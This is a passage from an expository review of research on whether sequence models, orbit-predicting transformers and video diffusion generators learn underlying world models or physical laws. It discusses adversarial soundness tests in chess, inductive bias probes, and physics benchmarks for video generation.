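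The researchers couldn't see token probabilities for these models, so they asked the models whether each new statement was possible. The scores therefore measure how consistent the models' judgements are, and include the effects of any slips in their written reasoning. The tested models were available in 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) proposes a related evaluation based on the states of chess games, because most measures of generated chess moves only compare strings of moves or boards.

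### Searching for a legal game that breaks the model

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the threshold by looking only at the move a model would play. They call a model sound if its chosen move is legal after every legal history, so a single illegal choice after a legal history disproves soundness. Their method needs a program that checks which moves are legal, but the domain doesn't have to be a finite automaton.

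An opponent can easily make the Connect-4 model that always rates all seven columns equally play an illegal move. If the model breaks the tie by always choosing column 1, the opponent can help fill that column, and the model's next move will then be illegal, however many rows the board has.

In chess, the strongest of Balogh and Jelasity's opponents plays White and searches all its legal moves. For each move, it finds the model's most probable illegal reply, and it then plays the move for which that probability is highest. For example, if the most probable illegal replies to three moves had probabilities of 0.02, 0.30 and 0.11, it would play the second move. The opponent wins if the model makes an illegal move or wrongly declares the game over.

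They trained 24 transformers with 86 million parameters each, on random games or on games played by people and chess engines, using several training methods. They started each test from 1,000 ten-move openings taken from the training games. On ordinary test games, models trained on the largest sets made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. None of the models was sound. A model trained in the standard way on 10 million random games failed in 97% of its games against the strongest opponent. An opponent that used the adversarial detours of Vafa and colleagues, always playing the legal move to which the model gave the lowest probability, made it fail in only 52%, so surviving detours is weak evidence of soundness.

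Some of the models' errors had little to do with the rules of chess and don't show that a model was wrong about where the pieces were. The training games were at most 150 moves long, and many models became unreliable in longer games. In more than half of its failures, the model trained on 10 million random games wrongly indicated that the game had ended.

A standard model trained on 16 million human games failed in about 38% of its games against the strongest opponent, far fewer than the model trained on random games. Balogh and Jelasity suspect that strong play makes a model concentrate its probability on a few good moves, which keeps its games close to positions it saw in training. When games began with 30 random legal moves by each side instead of a familiar opening, the failure rate rose to 86%.

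They also trained some models to predict the full set of legal moves instead of the next move played. This gave the highest legal-move rate, 99.98% on the human games. Yet that model failed in 90% of games against an opponent that played the legal move the model rated most likely. It typically failed only after well over 100 moves, which fits the problem with long games better than a general failure to learn the rules.

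Soundness is a lower standard than recovering the whole automaton. A model that always finds one legal move is sound even if it rejects every other legal move, so the method can't detect the missing route in the nine-intersection town. Balogh and Jelasity accept this limitation because learning a complete and correct set of rules from examples alone is theoretically impossible, even for some simple languages, while learning to produce only valid sequences is possible in principle. A user who wants directions or a chess move often needs only one legal answer.

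Against an opponent that chose its legal moves at random, the standard model trained on human games failed in 11% of games from familiar openings and in about half of games that began with 30 random moves by each side. The results from random openings partly answer the objection that hardly anyone plays against an opponent that searches for the model's weaknesses.

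## Whether a model that predicts orbits has learned gravity

Anyone with a street map could spot the taxi models' errors. But a model of planetary motion can predict orbits with almost no errors, so a researcher needs another way to find out whether it has learned anything beyond where planets go.

### Kepler's curves and Newton's law

In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Anyone who knows a planet's ellipse and its place on it can predict where the planet will be years later. But the ellipse doesn't give the strength of the Sun's pull, and it can't be used to work out what would happen if the Sun were heavier. Newton's law of gravitation covers both questions:

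F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton could derive Kepler's ellipses from this law and his laws of motion, and apply the same laws to problems unrelated to orbits.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the lead author of the taxi study, tests whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did has also come closer to learning Newton's law of gravity. The test is based on the idea that a scientist who knows the right law needs very few measurements to solve a new problem, because the law rules out most of the possible answers. A network that has learned the law should show the same inductive bias when it has little data.

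### The inductive bias probe

They call their test an inductive bias probe. Unlike the probes that read activations, it relies on fine-tuning, which means training a finished network further on a new and usually much smaller dataset. In the simplest version, a researcher takes these steps:

1. She assigns 0 or 1 at random to every state of the domain, and labels 100 sequences with the number that belongs to their state.
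2. She fine-tunes a copy of the network on those labels.
3. She records the copy's predictions for other sequences.
4. She repeats this with 100 different random assignments, starting from the original network each time.

No prediction for an unlabelled state is right or wrong, since its number was random. What matters is whether the copies behave as though only the state counted. Write m_D(x) for the prediction on sequence x after fine-tuning on dataset D, and φ(x) for the state that x leads to. The scores for respecting state (R-IB) and distinguishing state (D-IB) are then

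R-IB = P[ m_D(x) = m_D(x′) when φ(x) = φ(x′) ]

D-IB = 1 − P[ m_D(x) = m_D(x′) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ]

Suppose a counter starts at the left end of a row of five positions, and the tokens are "left", "stay" and "right". The sequences "right" and "right, stay" both lead to position 2, while "right, right" leads to position 3. Four fine-tuned copies make these predictions:

| Copy | "right" (position 2) | "right, stay" (position 2) | "right, right" (position 3) |
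|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two sequences that lead to position 2 get the same prediction from three of the four copies, so R-IB is 0.75. The prediction for "right, right" matches the one for "right" in three copies and the one for "right, stay" in two. Five of the eight comparisons between different states are therefore matches, so D-IB is 1 − 5/8, or 0.375.

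Both scores are needed because a network that always predicted 1 would respect state perfectly but distinguish nothing. Even a perfect network would score only about 0.5 for distinguishing here, because random labels give two positions the same number half the time. The published scores use an adjusted scale, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

Two planets are almost never in exactly the same state, so the orbit experiment needs a graded test. It measures how far apart the predictions for two trajectories are, averaged over all the fine-tuned copies of the network. Vafa and colleagues compare this distance with that of an oracle, a simple predictor that receives the true state. If the network extrapolates from its data as the oracle does, its predictions should be close for the same pairs of trajectories as the oracle's.

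### Accurate orbits and meaningless forces

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the positions of the star and planets at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token. Together the bins covered 100 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so each was about 2 million kilometres wide. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens.

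On new solar systems, the model's predicted positions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. When it predicted 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the squared error from assuming that the planet hadn't moved.

The inductive bias probe gave very different results. The labels were simple functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which make up the state in Newton's theory. The fine-tuned copies often made similar predictions for very different states, and their predictions often differed even when two states were nearly identical.

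Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict forces. They gave it the true force on the planets of our solar system at 1% of the points, and it predicted the force poorly at the others. Next they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems. To see what law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers.

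The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of predictions. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. Another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples when it was run on predictions from an oracle, which based each prediction on the two most similar known states. So the method works when the predictions are good.

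The oracle had an advantage because it received the masses and the network didn't. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own path around a much heavier star, so nobody could work it out from these positions. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two known forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data. Within one system only the distance changes, so a network that had learned the inverse-square rule could have calculated the system's other forces. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose motion does reveal their masses. That network yielded the formula F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which at least weakens with distance but is still wrong.

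They describe the network as behaving as if it had a different law for each sample, but all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network. Symbolic regression can return very different formulas for different samples of one irregular function, so the results are better evidence that the network followed no simple law than that it followed five different ones.

Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test on three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at 10 of them, and asked it to fill in the other 440 forces. They told the models that the planet was orbiting a sun but not that the numbers were forces. The missing forces are easy to calculate with the inverse-square rule. In the published example, the force is 2.91 × 10⁻⁵ when the planet is 26.99 AU from the sun. At the last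 step the planet is 25.62 AU away, so the force must be 2.91 × 10⁻⁵ × (26.99/25.62)², or 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

Most of the models' answers for the five solar systems were poor. Newton's law appears often in the text that such models learn from, so they probably had trouble recognising that it applied. The test was small, with only five solar systems, and stronger models have since replaced all three.

### States that allow the same next moves

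Vafa and colleagues also ran the simple version of the probe on the row of five positions and on Othello. They compared five kinds of network, all trained to predict the next token. Every network's top prediction was legal 100% of the time on the row and at least 99.2% of the time in Othello, but the probe scores were much lower:

| Network | Row, respecting | Row, distinguishing | Othello, respecting | Othello, distinguishing |
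|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Training on Othello games seems not to have improved the transformer's probe scores at all. After the same fine-tuning, a copy not trained on any games scored 0.71 for respecting state and 0.84 for distinguishing it. Yet the transformer had clearly learned something about the board from the games. When both versions learned to judge which colour had more discs, the one trained on games was right 96% of the time and the other 75%. A network with a low probe score can therefore still be useful for a new task. Across networks, though, better probe scores tended to go with better results on three tasks of this kind, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97.

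Vafa and colleagues found that networks were more likely to merge two states if both allowed the same legal next moves. They call a grouping of states by legal next moves a next-token partition. On the row, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow every move, and in Othello many different boards allow the same set of moves. The transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing Othello boards that allowed the same moves and 0.63 at distinguishing boards that didn't. All five networks showed this gap in both domains. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the boards were often wrong but still allowed exactly the right moves.

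Next-token training does little to discourage this kind of merging. The training moves on the row were random, so "left", "stay" and "right" are equally likely from position 2 and from position 3. A network can therefore treat the positions alike at that step without predicting any worse. The difference matters two moves later, since a counter can move left twice from position 3 but only once from position 2. But by then a transformer can recompute the position from the whole sequence.

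Teoh and colleagues argue that next-token training does not inherently push transformers to compress the past into a compact state with consistent update rules. The other four kinds of network have to carry a memory of limited size from one token to the next, which may be why they did better than the transformer on the row. They had no such consistent advantage in Othello.

### Coordinates, noise and a short memory

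In *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues replied that particular design choices had kept the orbit network from learning gravity. They identified three problems and proposed a remedy for each.

The first problem was how the network represented the bins. A network starts with a random list of numbers for each bin, so it has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues took the trained network that Vafa and colleagues had released and tried to recover each bin's coordinate from a weighted sum of its learned numbers. The R² was only 0.86, and a circular orbit reconstructed this way broke up into four blurred clouds. They argue that a network that represents position this poorly can't reliably work out the distance r, let alone 1/r².

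They studied the problem further with points oscillating along a line. For V bins and D training tokens, the quality of the map roughly followed

1 − R² = 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. With 7,000 bins, adding data eventually stopped helping much, but cutting the number of bins to 128 greatly improved the map.

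The poor map is probably not the whole explanation. A network that predicts positions with an R² above 0.9999 must have better access to them than a score of 0.86 suggests. Liu and colleagues looked for a linear map in the numbers that enter the network, and they accept that the network might store a map in nonlinear form.

Developers can avoid bins by giving the network continuous coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well. Liu and colleagues explain that small errors build up when the network's predictions become its next inputs, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. They added random noise to the past positions during training so the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every training set size they tried.

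The remaining problem was memory. The original network could look back over about a thousand tokens, but Newton's laws need only the last two positions if the force is known. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) = 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where a is the acceleration that gravity causes. Take a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the acceleration at that distance is also 1, with Δt = 0.2. Its last two positions are (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). If it carried on in a straight line, it would reach (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it towards the star by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, which gives (0.980, 0.199), correct to three decimal places.

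Liu and colleagues therefore trained networks that took different numbers of past positions as input. They used linear probes to look for the size and components of the force, and for quantities that describe the ellipse: half its length, half its width, and a vector that points along its long axis and indicates how elongated it is. The table shows the R² for each group, using the best layer for each quantity.

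| Quantities | Network that sees 2 positions | Network that sees 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

They conclude that a model with a long memory becomes Keplerian, meaning it fits an ellipse and continues it, while a model with a short memory becomes Newtonian and calculates forces.

Memory length changes what a probe can read, but the conclusion about Newton goes further than the evidence. Every orbit in this experiment had a star of the same strength, so the force depended only on the planet's current position and the network never had to infer a mass. Rearranging the equation above also gives the acceleration as a weighted sum of three positions. A network that holds the last two positions and accurately predicts the next one therefore has almost everything a linear probe needs to read the force's components, whether or not it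 calculates a force. Liu and colleagues didn't edit the force inside the network to see whether the planet's path changed, nor did they repeat the fine-tuning test that the original network had failed.

If the strength of the star's gravity is fixed, the two descriptions contain the same information. A planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, and its velocity can be calculated from the ellipse, its place on it and its direction of travel. The difference would matter if something disturbed the orbit, such as a collision. A network given only the last two positions would have no information about the old ellipse once both came after the collision, but one given the last 100 might keep fitting the old ellipse for some time. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model of the mechanism will do better in such unfamiliar cases, but they didn't test this.

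### Did the test erase the physics?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, blame the test instead of the network. They trained a transformer of the same size on orbits, left it unchanged and used a linear probe to read the force from one of its deeper layers. On 50 test sets that differed from the training data, the probe's correlation with the true force was 0.91, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions. When they fine-tuned the whole network to predict forces, as Vafa and colleagues had done, the correlation was 0.05. Fine-tuning also made the planet's speed and distance harder to read from the deeper layers. They conclude that the network had contained the physics and fine-tuning overwrote it.

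Fine-tuning can also make a network appear to have learned more in its original training than it did. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predicted a simulated supernova badly, and linear probes recovered the supernova's energy with a correlation of at most about 0.2. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, presumably because the network learned the answer from the new labels.

Their orbit result also has weaknesses. The best formula they recovered from the linear probe was 0.1/r² plus a leftover term that depended on the distance and the star's mass. In Newton's law both masses multiply 1/r², but neither appeared in the formula's inverse-square term. They also fine-tuned with a learning rate five times as high as the one Vafa and colleagues had found best. The learning rate sets how much each example changes the network, so the higher rate alone could have done extra damage.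 The comparison also appears to favour the linear probe, because it learned from systems with many different star masses, while the fine-tuning data contained only one.

Even if Internò and colleagues are right that fine-tuning erased the law, Vafa and colleagues were asking what happens when people adapt a network to a new task, and fine-tuning is a common way to do that. A law that is lost in fine-tuning is of little use to someone who adapts the network that way. The work of Internò and colleagues suggests that a person who needs forces may do better to leave the network unchanged and train a small readout.

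*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) kept next-token prediction and the 7,000 bins but added physical guidance during training. In one version, the network also had to predict each planet's angular momentum, which depends on its mass, distance and sideways speed and stays constant along an orbit. Across three training runs, this reduced the average squared error in position from 1.08 to 0.14 AU², although the results without it varied widely from run to run.

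The networks still predicted forces poorly. Christou and colleagues fine-tuned each network on 25 known forces per orbit and measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true directions, where 1 is perfect. The average was 0.337 for the plain network and 0.544 for the best of nine versions, which used positions relative to the star and an extra objective about change over time. A cosine of 0.544 corresponds to an error of about 57 degrees, even though the true force always points at the star. These force results, from one training run per version, suggest that a network can become much better at predicting orbits, even with bins, while learning little that helps with forces.

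### Whether the fault lies in prediction or in the design

Liu and colleagues trained all their networks to predict the next position, but the networks differed in what probes could read from them. Training a network to predict can therefore lead it to encode something close to a force, but it doesn't favor forces over ellipses when both predict well. The networks with longer memories made more accurate predictions, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse method being less sensitive to noise. A developer choosing by accuracy would have picked the Keplerian network, and on the usefulness view that would be correct for anyone who only wants to know where planets will be.

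Liu and colleagues chose a memory of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws. That choice wouldn't even work on the original data, in which star masses varied. Two positions give a planet's velocity but not the strength of its star's pull. The network would need at least a third position to calculate the acceleration, and from that the star's mass.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses an imaginary mechanical neural network from Kepler's time to describe a similar problem. One version fits curves to a planet's position in the sky. The other uses a few geometric quantities to describe the planet's motion around the Sun, but its builder would already have assumed that planets follow simple paths around the Sun.

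A short memory is a much weaker assumption than that, since many physical laws depend only on the recent past. Someone studying an unknown system could train networks with different memory lengths and choose the one with the shortest memory that predicts nearly as well as the rest. This doesn't require knowing the law, but none of these studies tested it on a system whose law was unknown. The researcher would also have to decide what to look for inside the network, because they can use a linear probe to find a force only if somebody has already thought of forces. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

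There is also no good evidence that scale alone would solve the problem. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) compared five network designs on eight kinds of physical system under 25 test conditions. More complex training data, pretraining and larger networks each helped in some conditions, but none reliably enabled the networks to generalize to unfamiliar ones.

Language models that can run experiments offer another way to look for unknown laws. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) places them in simulated worlds whose physics differs from ours. In one world, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 16 rounds of experiments and found that gravity weakened as 1/r instead of 1/r². It missed a constant force that pushed everything north, and it wrongly concluded that every particle attracted the others. Its explanation scored 4 out of 10. It had justified the 1/r law with a textbook result about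 gravity in two dimensions, but no textbook result would have led it to the northward force.

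## Whether video generators have learned physics

A video generator receives only pictures, whereas the orbit networks received each planet's coordinates as numbers. The generator would therefore have to learn to identify and locate objects before it could learn how they move. Even so, some companies that build video generators have suggested that their systems could become simulators of the physical world.

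### How a diffusion model makes a video

Most current video generators are diffusion models that work on latents, which are much smaller blocks of numbers that a separate network, a variational autoencoder (VAE), computes from video frames. To make a clip, the program starts with a latent Z of random numbers. A transformer divides it into patches, each covering a small area for a short time, and uses attention to compare every patch with the others. From this it computes v, the direction in which the numbers should change to become more like the latent of a real clip. The program then takes a small step, Z(t + Δt) = Z(t) + Δt × v(Z(t), t), where t goes from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished latent. After a few dozen steps, the VAE turns the latent into frames. A text prompt or some opening frames can guide every step.

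A diffusion model generates all the frames of a video together. Unlike a physics simulator, which calculates each state from the previous one, it has no separate state or update rule. Anything it has learned about motion must be in the calculation of v.

### Predicting pixels or predicting abstractions

In early 2024, OpenAI introduced its Sora generator with a report, *Video generation models as world simulators*, that described such models as "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, quote this claim and explain the reasoning behind it. Supporters argue that a network can't predict how a video continues unless it has learned that things fall and that pouring juice into water changes the water's colour. Sceptics answer that a network that only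 watches videos can't tell causes from correlations, because it can't change something and see what happens.

Yann LeCun objects to the goal of predicting every pixel, because much of what a camera records is unpredictable, such as how each leaf on a tree will move in the wind. A network trained this way has to use capacity on the leaves, or average over their possible movements and produce a blur. A driver passing the tree needs to predict the car in front and can ignore the leaves. Diffusion models largely avoid the blur by generating one possible arrangement of leaves instead of an average, but LeCun's point about wasted capacity still applies to them.

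His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. According to *A Survey* (2025), the video version, V-JEPA, learns abstract representations by predicting missing parts of a video. Developers hide part of a clip, and a network called the encoder turns the visible part into lists of numbers. Another network, the predictor, uses these to guess the numbers that an encoder would produce from the hidden part. Training reduces the error in these guesses. It also changes the encoder, so the representation can leave out unpredictable details. The encoder could also make prediction perfect but useless by giving every clip the same numbers, so developers add safeguards against this.

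V-JEPA can't produce a video, but researchers can use its prediction errors as a measure of surprise. They show it a possible event and an impossible one, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, and check whether the impossible clip causes larger errors. In 2025 Quentin Garrido, LeCun and colleagues found that prediction in representation space passed tests of this kind. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) summarises the result by saying that pixel prediction stayed closer to chance.

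### Simulated balls and blocks

According to *World Models*, current video generators capture regularities, such as objects generally falling and liquids flowing, but do not strictly enforce physical laws. Few networks trained on data strictly enforce anything, so it is more useful to ask how far these regularities extend beyond the training clips. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) could measure this in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* because they made all the training clips for their diffusion models.

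The researchers simulated three kinds of motion in two dimensions: a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball falling under gravity while moving sideways. They trained networks of 22 million to 310 million parameters, each on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million clips of one kind of motion. At test time, each network received the first three frames, which are enough to show a ball's velocity, and generated the rest. A program then measured the balls' velocities from the generated pixels.

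For motion at constant speed, the largest of these networks had an average velocity error of 0.012 after training on 3 million clips. It had almost no room to improve, because the measuring program had an error of 0.010 even on the simulator's own videos. When the ball's size or speed was outside the training range, the same network's error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. Adding training clips or enlarging the network did not consistently reduce this error. The medium-sized network's error went from 0.433 to 0.328 and then to 0.358 as the number of clips rose, and a still larger network with 456 million parameters did no better.

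Kang and colleagues trained a network on clips of balls moving right at speeds from 2.5 to 4.0, then gave it slower balls. In the generated videos, these balls tended to speed up towards the training range. When the training data also included mirror images of the clips, some slow balls turned round after the opening frames and moved left. Kang and colleagues conclude that the network imitates the closest training example instead of applying a general rule. That may be right, but closeness can't depend on velocity alone, because a slow ball moving right is closer in velocity to a fast one moving right than to any ball moving left.

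Another network was trained only on very slow and very fast balls. Given a ball of medium speed, it generated one whose speed drifted towards one extreme or the other. When the gap in the training speeds was narrower, it handled most of the missing speeds correctly. Collisions gave a similar result. Errors were small for missing combinations of speeds surrounded by familiar ones, and large for combinations beyond them. The pendulum table has the same strengths and weaknesses.

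To find out what makes two clips similar for these networks, Kang and colleagues trained one on red balls and blue squares, then showed it the opening frames of a blue ball. The ball turned into a blue square as soon as those frames ended, and a red square turned into a ball, in all 1,400 test cases. In another test, a network trained only on small red balls and large blue ones changed the ball's size and kept its colour in all 202 cases with an unfamiliar pairing. Comparisons of every pair of attributes showed that colour was the most likely to stay the same, followed by size, velocity and shape.

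In every training clip in the first of these tests, objects kept their shape and red objects were balls. The clips didn't show which rule to follow when the two conflicted, so the order mainly reflects the network's inductive bias. A physicist would keep the rule about shape. Kang and colleagues think this bias may explain why commercial generators often fail to preserve objects' shapes.

The networks did much better with new combinations of familiar things. Kang and colleagues simulated scenes in which balls, bars, jars and other objects fell and hit each other. Each scene had a red ball and four of eight other types of object, which makes 70 possible combinations. They reserved ten combinations for testing and had people judge whether the generated clips looked physically wrong.

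| Combinations in training | Training clips | Wrong on familiar combinations | Wrong on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

These results are for the network with 456 million parameters. A smaller network with 90 million, trained on 60 combinations, was wrong on 24% of clips with new combinations, so size helped here. Kang and colleagues advise developers to collect more varied combinations and not just more clips, although their experiment increased both together. This test was also easier to pass than the earlier ones, since a clip can look right to a person even when a ball's speed is wrong.

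In simpler tests, networks combined whole events. One network was trained on videos of a blue square sliding past a stationary red ball, and of a red ball bouncing off a wall while the square stayed still. It correctly generated both objects moving at once. A generator trained on a huge variety of video might therefore handle many new scenes by recombining familiar events, without having learned a law that works at unfamiliar speeds. These networks were small and trained only on simple shapes, so the experiments can't show how a commercial generator behaves.

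### Filming real experiments

Motamed and colleagues tested such generators against real footage. Their benchmark, Physics-IQ, covers 66 experiments with solids, fluids, light, heat and magnetism. In one, a rubber duck interrupts a chain of falling dominoes, and in another, a burning match goes into a glass of water. They ran each experiment twice and filmed it from three angles, which gave 396 clips of 8 seconds. A generator receives the first 3 seconds of a clip, or only the last frame of that opening, usually with a description that doesn't reveal the outcome. It then generates the next 5 seconds.

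A program marks which pixels change from frame to frame in the real clip and the generated one, then compares the two. The simplest measure divides the area where both show movement by the area where either does. If movement covers 100 pixels in the real clip and 80 in the generated one, with 40 in common, the score is 40/140, or 0.29. A stricter version compares the clips at each moment, so timing counts, and another accounts for how much movement occurs at each place. A fourth measure is the average squared difference between pixel values.

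Two real takes of an experiment never match exactly, so the benchmark scales its results to give a second real take 100%. Before scaling, a second real take scored 0.678 on average on the simplest measure, compared with 0.204 for the best generator.

In January 2025, Google's VideoPoet had the highest physics score of eight models, at 29.5%, and Sora had the lowest, at 10.0%. Motamed and colleagues also measured realism by asking another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to identify the generated clip in pairs of real and generated clips. It was right 77.3% of the time for VideoPoet but only 55.6% for Sora, where guessing would give 50%. Sora had the most realistic clips by this measure, despite its low physics score. Across all eight models, the correlation between realism and physics scores was not statistically significant (r = −0.46, p = 0.25). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because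 with only eight models a correlation must be stronger than about 0.7 in either direction to be significant.

Some low scores had little to do with a model's grasp of physics. Sora often cut to a different view, which the measures penalise heavily, and Motamed and colleagues expected a version that kept the camera still to do much better. Many models also received only one frame, which doesn't show how fast anything is moving. VideoPoet's score fell from 29.5% to 20.3% when it had to work from a single frame. Other failures were clearly physical. In the match experiment, Runway Gen 3 made a candle appear from nowhere as the flame touched the water, and the match then lit the candle.

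Two of the benchmark's creators later helped to audit it. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) report that 69 of the 198 test clips had unclear descriptions. One description didn't say how fast a tennis ball was rolling towards a rubber duck, so neither a person nor a model could predict what the ball would do to the duck. In 59 clips, the program had also counted movement that wasn't part of the effect under test, such as the rotation of a platform.

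Rädsch and colleagues corrected these problems, wrote prompts in the style each developer recommends and tested six newer models. Wan 2.2, an open model from Alibaba, fell from first place to third, behind Grok Imagine Video and HunyuanVideo-1.5. P-Video fell from fourth to last. Sora 2 gained the most, largely because the new prompts stopped much of its unwanted camera movement, but it still came fifth. It also did notably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025, so a score for a commercial service may not stay accurate for long. None of the eight models from January 2025 was among these six, and the scoring has changed, so the old best score of 29.5% is weak evidence about current generators.

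### Pairs of videos that should differ

Other benchmarks check whether a clip breaks a physical law. *WorldModelBench* (2025), for example, gives each clip one point for each of five laws it follows, including that objects don't pass through each other. But a generator can make a good clip without working out what would happen. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that if the prompt says an apple falls, a falling apple may show only that the generator followed the prompt.

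*What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares two clips that start from the same photograph, taken from a real recording of driving or a robot arm. The two prompts differ in one physical detail and don't mention the result. For instance, a van drives beside the camera car at the same speed, and then the camera car either accelerates or brakes hard. The camera car should end up ahead of the van if it accelerates and behind it if it brakes.

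The benchmark has 319 such pairs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judges the clips. It checks whether each clip follows its prompt, respects physics and keeps the scene stable. It then makes similar checks on each pair, including whether the two outcomes differ in the right way. On a sample of 421 clips or pairs with human ratings, its decisions matched people's 82% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with each other. The table gives pass rates for five of the nine models.

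| Model | Average for single clips | Average for pairs | Correct difference in outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 69.0% | 51.7% | 45.1% |
| Veo 3.1 | 68.9% | 50.9% | 44.8% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 69.5% | 41.8% | 32.0% |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 50.8% | 32.9% | 14.7% |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 51.7% | 27.0% | 10.7% |

The average for pairs makes weak models look better than they are. One of its four parts checks that the background is the same in both clips. A model that produced the same clip twice despite the change would pass that part every time and fail the other three, averaging 25%. The four open models averaged 27.8%. The last column better measures whether a generator responds to a physical change.

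Part of the gap that Cai and colleagues emphasise between single clips and pairs arises because both clips in a pair must pass. Grok Imagine followed its prompt in 69.2% of clips. If its successes were independent, it would follow both prompts in about 48% of pairs, close to the 49.2% that passed. HunyuanVideo-1.5 passed the physics check in 64.4% of single clips, so the same calculation predicts about 41% of pairs, but only 12.2% passed.

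Cai and colleagues worry most about pairs in which each clip looks fine on its own. Of 314 cases that passed every check on individual clips, 8.3% did not show the correct difference between outcomes. Someone using the generator to choose between two actions would have no warning that it had treated them alike.

Success also depended on what changed. Outcomes differed correctly in 40.4% of pairs that varied the force or degree of an action, 14.2% of those that varied friction, and 7.4% of those that varied an object's mass. Cai and colleagues suspect that generators respond to changes that have dramatic visible effects, such as a sudden acceleration. Both clips begin with the same photograph, so a model can learn that a cup is heavy only from the prompt. A model that fails may therefore have some information about how heavy things move but not have connected the word "heavy" with the cup.

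*A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (October 2026) presents a benchmark built by simulating a scene, then deleting, moving or resizing one object, or changing only its mass, and running the simulation again. This gives a reference video for each of 2,832 changed scenes, so the benchmark doesn't need a model to decide what should have happened. Some changes alter which events occur, such as whether two objects collide, while others affect only the details or timing of the motion.

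### Tasks without specific training

The best evidence from outputs for the optimistic view comes from Google's Veo 3. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, several of whom had also worked on Physics-IQ, gave it images with instructions. They reported that it could do many tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, such as outlining objects, detecting edges and solving simple mazes. According to *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025), Veo 3 can also generate a video of a basketball bouncing down a staircase in which the ball moves consistently with gravity and conservation of momentum and deforms as it hits each step.

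Such a range of abilities is hard to explain if the network only replays stored clips. It fits Kang and colleagues' finding that networks can combine familiar events in new ways. But basketballs are common in videos, and people outside Google can't check which tasks resemble the training data. A convincing bounce also doesn't show that the network can predict what would happen if the ball were twice as heavy. Veo 3.1, a later version, gave the correct difference in outcome for fewer than half of the pairs in What-If World.

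### Reading physics from activations

A generator may also have learned more than its outputs show. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) looked for physical information in the activations of three diffusion models, WAN-1.3B, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B. They used clips of possible and impossible events from two benchmarks, IntPhys and InfLevel. In the impossible clips, an object might vanish, change shape or jump from one place to another.

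A diffusion model normally produces clips from noise, so the researchers needed a way to pass an existing clip through it. They compressed the clip with the VAE and ran the generation steps backwards:

Z(t − Δt) = Z(t) − Δt × v(Z(t), t)

After 100 steps the latent had become noise, and running the model forwards recovered the clip with small flaws. Esmati and colleagues recorded the activations along the way, trained linear probes on 60% of the clips to tell possible events from impossible ones, and tested the probes on the rest.

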